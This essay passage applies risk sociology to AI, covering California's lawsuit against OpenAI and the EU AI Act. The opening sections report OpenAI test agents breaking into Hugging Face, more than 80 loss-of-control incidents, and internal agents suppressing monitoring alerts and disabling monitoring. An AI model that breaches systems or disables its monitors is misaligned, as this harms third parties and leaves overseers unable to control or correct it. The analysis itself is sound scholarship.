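In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. The suit relies on consumer protection and nuisance law, so treating it as a test of Beck's concept of organised irresponsibility is an inference.

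California identifies OpenAI as the decision-maker. Its complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, alleging that they ignored warning signs and monitored their experiments inadequately, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

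Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, is more doubtful that the law is adequate. Around 1,200 agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and he argues that no single model explains what they did together. Liability law requires an actor, an action and a harm, and he thinks it fails when causes are spread over thousands of interactions. This is close to organised irresponsibility, though Fortunato bases his argument on incentives. His argument seems wrong for this case because one company ran all the agents. A court need not work out which agent did what, any more than it needs to know which of a factory's pipes leaked. The argument would be much stronger if agents from several companies had caused the damage together.

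The harm so far is modest. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and affected no other customer-facing models or datasets. In Luhmann's terms, OpenAI took a risk that was a danger to Hugging Face's customers. Most of the state's case concerns possible future harm. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's view that OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure and the public, which would make it a public nuisance. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026) adds that people should not have to pay to protect themselves from the company's experiments. Beck made much the same complaint about ministries after Chernobyl and about encryption after Snowden.

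The state has to prove its case, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Unlike the victims of German air pollution, the state has subpoena power. Attorney General Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September, as announced in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

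In a nuisance case, the state may also not need to trace individual injuries, because nuisance law protects rights that a whole community shares. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint, and it did not require proof of whose paint was in which house. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019. The ruling closely resembles the Japanese pollution rulings Beck admired, and suggests that California's relations of definition are already less favourable to companies than West Germany's were in 1986.

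OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The first part of this reply fits a pattern Beck described, in which no one in particular has to answer for a shared problem. But if the other labs do have the same problem, a judgment against OpenAI alone would leave much of the danger in place.

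The lawsuit names defendants, which is evidence against Beck's concept of organised irresponsibility, though how strong depends on the outcome. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts can also count the people a company misled, which could make the penalty far larger. Beyond the penalty, the state wants court-ordered changes and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. If it wins those, existing law will have held a company responsible for a new kind of danger within a few years of its appearance. If a judge decides that access to five datasets is not a public nuisance, Beck's concept will look stronger. Even a win would be little evidence that companies can be held responsible for more diffuse harms, such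 as misinformation produced with many companies' models, for which nobody has comparable records.

### AI compared with reactors and chemicals

Authors have written about a "digital risk society" since at least 2016, when the Australian sociologist Deborah Lupton gave that title to a handbook chapter. They draw on Beck to varying degrees. The DSA Observatory's *What do we talk about when we talk about risk?* places him at the end of a short history of risk that begins with maritime insurance. *Between doubt and deference* (Strong and Ansons, 2025) argues that AI platforms are moving trust from institutions to networks of users, an argument related to Beck's claim that experts lose authority.

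Luusua and Ylipulli (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Risk in Design*, discuss Beck at more length. They criticize people who study AI for talking constantly about its risks without examining the concept of risk. They combine Beck's view of whole societies with the anthropologist Åsa Boholm's attention to everyday life, and discuss self-driving cars and facial recognition as well as general AI. They propose to understand technology as the practice of trying to reduce risk, which produces new risks. They group superintelligent AI with nuclear fallout and pandemics, as disasters that people fear and that cross borders. Their criticism is milder than Beck's, since he thought that the institutions managing such dangers were part of the problem.

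The analogy holds in several ways. Like the Dutch parents, people often cannot tell that an AI system has affected them, and they depend on experts to find out. The effects cross borders, and private firms make many of the important decisions. The analogy fails physically, because the danger from a model, unlike the danger from caesium, depends on its users. Nobody can withdraw fallout, but a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, though not one that people have already downloaded.

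AI also differs from the hazards Beck had in mind because companies promote it as a tool for predicting risk. Forecasters use it to predict floods, and banks use it to detect fraud. A nuclear reactor does not help anyone estimate the chance of a meltdown, but AI could help calculate some of the risks Beck considered incalculable, including risks from AI itself if one model monitors another. This only helps if the monitoring works. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Nuclear fallout cannot disable the instruments that detect it, so in this respect AI is arguably worse than the hazards Beck had in mind.

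Another difference is that AI's developers are themselves warning about it. Sik (2026), a Hungarian sociologist writing on the news site 444, finds it unusual for the people who profit most from a technology to warn of its worst consequences. Leading figures in the industry say that a turn towards irreversible catastrophe could come within months, and he thinks this is a reason to take them seriously. CFC manufacturers, by contrast, disputed the damage to the ozone layer when chemists first suggested it. There is a precedent for the developers' warnings in biology, since the scientists who developed genetic engineering agreed on voluntary restrictions at Asilomar, California, in 1975.

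Beck expected people to deny dangers more as the dangers grew, and AI developers' public warnings are evidence against that. The warnings also give developers influence over what counts as a danger, and saying that a product could end the world also implies that it is powerful. A company risks less by issuing general warnings than by disclosing its own failures. If California's figures are right, OpenAI had left more than 50 such failures out of its public reports.

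## The EU AI Act examined through the sociology of risk

### What the Act covers and which duties apply

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, is risk-based regulation, meaning that its duties grow stricter as a system's assessed risk rises. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, which is close to the insurer's formula of probability times loss (*p* × *L*). But nobody has to estimate either number to find out which rules apply to a system, because legislators sorted most uses into risk classes in advance.

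*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) describes the Act's risk classes. The Act bans a few practices, including some kinds of social scoring and manipulation. A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products, such as medical devices, or if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers (the companies that put them on the market) must manage the risks, check the training data, keep documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. The main requirement for chatbots and image generators is disclosure that they are AI. Only voluntary codes apply to all other systems.

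A list of uses does not suit a general-purpose model, which people can use for almost anything. The Act therefore has a separate class for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society. It presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations for a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens (pieces of text) of training data, so a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. The number of operations is easy to check, but it measures the size of the training run, not the probability or severity of harm.

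In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review calls the delay of many high-risk duties the amendment's most significant change. For Annex III systems, these duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). As of December 2026, these duties, which form the core of the Act, do not yet apply.

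Most of the rest of the Act already applies. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the original prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, though Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* notes that older models have until 2027 to comply. Enforcement and the requirement that chatbots identify themselves both began in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). On 2 December, a further ban took effect on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Slovenian regulator AKOS describes this ban in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

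The delay arose because the Act leaves much of its detail to harmonised standards, and the two private European organisations drafting them, CEN and CENELEC, missed their August 2025 deadline. The European Commission called the standards voluntary but "decisive for legal certainty" and proposed giving companies more time.

### Precaution, and the scholars who cite Beck

The precautionary principle is EU law's version of the precaution that Beck wanted in place of compensation. Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, trace it from German and Swedish environmental law through the North Sea conferences to the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under the Declaration, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Guidance from the European Commission in 2000 required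 officials to identify a possible harm, evaluate it scientifically as far as they could, and find that uncertainty remained before invoking the principle. Their measures had to be proportionate and open to revision, and could shift the burden of proof.

Vargas and De Gregorio argue that EU digital law is based on constitutional values instead of scientific precaution. Companies do much of the risk assessment that public agencies and their scientists used to do. The harms are to rights and democracy, which cannot be measured in physical units as air pollution can. The usual outcome is mitigation and reporting, where a precautionary regulator might have refused permission. A drug company needs a public agency's approval before it sells a medicine, whereas most providers of high-risk AI will certify their own systems. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes a similar comparison with environmental impact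 assessment, which requires a public decision before a project begins. The AI Act is closer to anti-money-laundering rules, under which firms manage their own risks and supervisors check their records.

The point about who does the assessing is convincing, but the contrast between science and values is too sharp. The West German smog readings were in micrograms, yet including the wooded suburbs in the average was a choice about whose exposure mattered. Conversely, investigators could count the families whom the Dutch tax authority wrongly penalised. In both cases, measurement can establish how much harm there is but not how much is acceptable.

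Vargas and De Gregorio cite Beck only in two footnotes, once for the phrase "risk society" and once for the observation that unequal access to information is not new. The second footnote touches on what Beck called relations of definition, the rules about proof and responsibility, but the paper does not develop this idea.

Beck is more prominent in Grozdanovski and De Cooman's *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!* (2023), which opens with his account of a society that distributes "bads" and presents AI as the latest source of them, but the analysis relies on evidence theory, the study of how courts and others establish facts. Grozdanovski and De Cooman found that when the Commission prepared its 2021 proposal for the Act, it mostly collected the opinions of selected stakeholders, with hardly any measurements. They also found that it disregarded what it had learned on important points, such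 as whether to regulate AI as a whole or sector by sector. They warn that this approach can produce rules based on exaggerated fears.

That is a fair complaint about the Commission's preparation, but it fits poorly with Beck's view that demanding proof often leaves a danger in place. Grozdanovski and De Cooman could answer that asking lawmakers to investigate before they legislate is different from making victims prove their injuries.

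*A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*, a 2025 article by Amodio, cites Beck in its first footnote as one of four authors on contested expertise and systemic risk. Amodio's framework comes from Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, who argued in the 1990s that ordinary expert advice fails when facts are uncertain, values are in dispute, stakes are high and decisions are urgent. They proposed letting people beyond the usual experts judge the quality of the evidence. Amodio thinks the EU AI Act acknowledges that AI is unpredictable but relies on risk categories and certificates that assume it is predictable.

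Amodio's main concern is the standards. A company that follows them has a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities treat it as complying with the Act. CEN and CENELEC invite consumer groups and trade unions to take part, but large companies have far more staff and money for years of committee work. Amodio sees the same imbalance in the code of practice for general-purpose models. Civil society groups complained that its third draft made key categories of systemic risk optional.

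Beck's concept of relations of definition would fit this argument better than anything Amodio cites him for, since the committees are deciding what counts as proof of safety. Amodio also criticises the Act for relying on quantifiable metrics, which appears to contradict Vargas and De Gregorio's claim that values have replaced measurement. Both descriptions can be true, because legislators stated the aims as rights and the standards committees now have to turn those rights into something a company can test and an auditor can check.

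### Kusche's three paradoxes

In 2024 the German sociologist Isabel Kusche published an analysis of the Act based mainly on the sociology of risk. She mentions Curran's Beckian account of the digital economy and considers taking the same approach. She suggests that a follower of Beck could criticise the Act for neglecting other concerns, such as the disruption of labour markets. She chose Luhmann instead because she wanted to explain why the European debate took the form it did, and his theory is about how people attribute harm to decisions.

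She closely read the Commission's draft of April 2021, the Council's revision of December 2022, the Parliament's amendments of June 2023, the agreed text, and a leaked table that compared all four. She also read the Commission's 2020 White Paper and the 2019 ethics guidelines that the draft drew on. In each, she examined how the drafters decided which harms to cover. She found that they used fundamental rights as legal rules, as political values and as a reason to trust AI, and that each use led to a paradox.

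The legal paradox starts from Luhmann's view that law stabilises expectations by letting people keep relying on a rule even after someone has broken it. The drafters wanted the Act to provide this certainty, with fundamental rights as its fixed benchmark. Yet they justified the Act by saying that AI may harm those same rights, and so declared that the expectations they meant to stabilise were uncertain. Kusche concedes that this is less paradoxical than it looks, because fundamental rights are principles that courts have always weighed against other aims. It may not be a paradox at all, since laws against burglary also respond to a threat to a right, and they don't imply that property rights have become uncertain.

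Kusche's argument about values is much stronger. Regulators of nuclear power used to ask experts how likely an accident was and then decide politically whether to accept the risk. They could at least try to separate the two steps, though they never did so completely. That isn't possible under the Act, because deciding whether a system endangers equality or dignity is already a value judgement. Kusche finds every entry in Annex III plausible, but she finds no rule that produces the list, which the EU institutions bargained over. Article 7 lets the Commission add uses whose risk is "equivalent to or greater than" that of the listed ones, but she sees no method for establishing equivalence. It does list factors to consider, such as how many people a system affects and whether they can reverse the outcome, but it doesn't explain how to weigh them. Systemic risk under Article 51 (52a in the text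 she read) also requires someone to judge which effects on society are negative. Kusche expects standards bodies with no experience of fundamental rights to make many of these judgements without anyone noticing.

The last paradox concerns trust. The drafters wanted people to trust AI systems because the systems respect fundamental rights, but people need reassurance only because the systems may violate those rights. Article 82 (67 in Kusche's text) lets authorities act against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. This is not necessarily circular. Flying puts passengers' safety at risk, but they trust an airline because of its safety record, and that trust is reasonable if someone independent has checked the aircraft. But most high-risk AI will not have such a check. Kusche adds that trust often makes no practical difference, since employees can't opt out of being evaluated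 by an AI system.

Kusche concludes that the Act will have practical consequences but is unlikely to create the conditions for trustworthy AI. One can accept most of her analysis and still think the duties worthwhile, because a politically chosen limit can prevent harm even if no experiment could show that it is the right one, as with a minimum age of 18 for buying alcohol. Orwat and colleagues also find that the Act depends on value choices, including which idea of fairness to use, how to balance conflicting rights and how much risk to accept. They ask who should make these choices and call for more political and scientific debate about them. They also justify regulating in advance on the grounds that people often cannot detect or prove that an algorithm has treated them unfairly.

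This reply works well for Annex III, which elected politicians debated and approved, but less well for the standards, for the reasons Amodio gives.

### A CV-screening tool

Annex III includes tools that filter job applications. Suppose 500 women and 500 men, equally qualified, apply to a company, and its screening tool picks 40 of the women and 60 of the men for interview. A fair tool would have picked about 50 of each, so about ten women miss an interview because of the bias, and each woman's chance of being one of them is 10 in 500, or 2 percent. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental tool with this kind of bias, which had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's".

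The Act defines risk by the severity of harm as well as its probability. Suppose a biased hiring tool denies about ten women an interview, and one interview in ten leads to a job. The women lose about one job in total, and an economist could measure the harm as lost wages. A lawyer might answer that sex discrimination violates a fundamental right whatever the job pays. So even when the probability can be found by counting, the severity depends on values, as Kusche would expect. Annex III avoids the calculation by treating all such tools as high-risk, including any that are fairer than the human recruiters they replace.

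Beck's concept of relations of definition raises the question of what a rejected woman could prove. EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she presents facts that suggest discrimination. The most useful fact is the split between 40 and 60, but she knows only that she was unsuccessful. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of Galina Meister, whom a German company had twice turned down without an interview. It held that EU law did not entitle her to learn whether the company had hired someone else, though a court could take the company's refusal to tell her into account.

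The AI Act will improve matters somewhat from December 2027, when employers will have to tell applicants that they use an AI hiring tool, and providers will have to examine their data for bias and keep records that authorities can inspect. But the provider will normally certify its own tool, and most private employers will not have to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment that the Act requires of public bodies.

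It is also unclear how much bias is too much. American regulators long used a rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of another's. Here the rates are 8 and 12 percent, a ratio of two-thirds, so the tool would fail that test. EU law has no such number, and a standards committee could end up choosing one.

Fines under the Act do not go to the applicant. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive, under which courts would in some circumstances have presumed that a company's fault caused an AI system's harmful output. The directive would have moved Europe a little closer to the Japanese pollution rulings that Beck admired.

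In Luhmann's terms, the employer who uses the tool takes the risk of missing good candidates or being fined, while for the applicants the tool is a danger that someone else chose. Returning to human recruiters would also be a decision, and would expose some applicants to different prejudices. Luhmann explains better than Beck why people would keep arguing about the tool even if it improved. Beck's concept is more useful to a legislator, because it helps identify rules that a parliament could change.

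### Whether AI has become a political conflict

In an earlier chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and/as Risk*, Kusche (2023) argued that the language of risk depoliticises AI. Officials like to turn political problems into questions that research can answer. Crime, for example, becomes a matter of predicting which neighbourhoods will have the most break-ins next month. Opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops resisted this by insisting that nobody could even specify what was unknown, and rejected the possible harm on principle. Kusche thought such resistance would be harder with AI because ethics guidelines had already turned the principles on which people might reject it into items for experts to measure and trade off. Automation has a similar effect, since a decision about who receives welfare becomes a decision about which system to use.

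She concluded that a conflict between those who decide about AI and those affected by it was "not in sight". She allowed that this might change, but saw reason to think it would not as long as people debated AI in terms of risk.

There were already signs of such a conflict when she was writing. In August 2020, English school-leavers protested in the streets against an algorithm that had lowered nearly 40 percent of the grades their teachers had predicted, and the government dropped it within days. The algorithm was a fairly simple statistical model, not machine learning, but the students were affected by an automated decision. In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike, partly over AI, and won limits on its use.

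The largest public opposition of 2026 has been to data centers. On 3 November, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) reported that voters sided against the industry almost everywhere. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026), the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

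This is a clear conflict between deciders and affected, since companies choose where to build and neighbours live with the consequences. But the stated grounds have little to do with automated decisions about people, Kusche's main subject, and would apply equally to a data center that stored holiday photographs. Dislike of AI may have won the campaigns some votes, though the stated grounds aren't evidence of that. The complaints are closer to the ones Beck described in 1986, except that residents can notice a higher electricity bill without instruments. The ballots are also an imperfect test because Kusche was writing mainly about Europe.

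California's lawsuit against OpenAI is more directly about AI, since it concerns what the company's agents did. The state is suing on behalf of people who had no say in the experiments. Still, an attorney general brought the case, and it is not a popular movement like the one against nuclear power.

Kusche was probably wrong to expect the language of risk to prevent conflict. Describing pollution as a risk has not calmed people who live near data centers. European legislators have also rejected some harms outright under a risk-based law, as they did with the Omnibus's new ban on AI-generated intimate images. Her account fits the rest of the Omnibus better. Elected politicians approved a sixteen-month delay in protecting job applicants, which the Commission justified by saying that technical committees had not finished their work.
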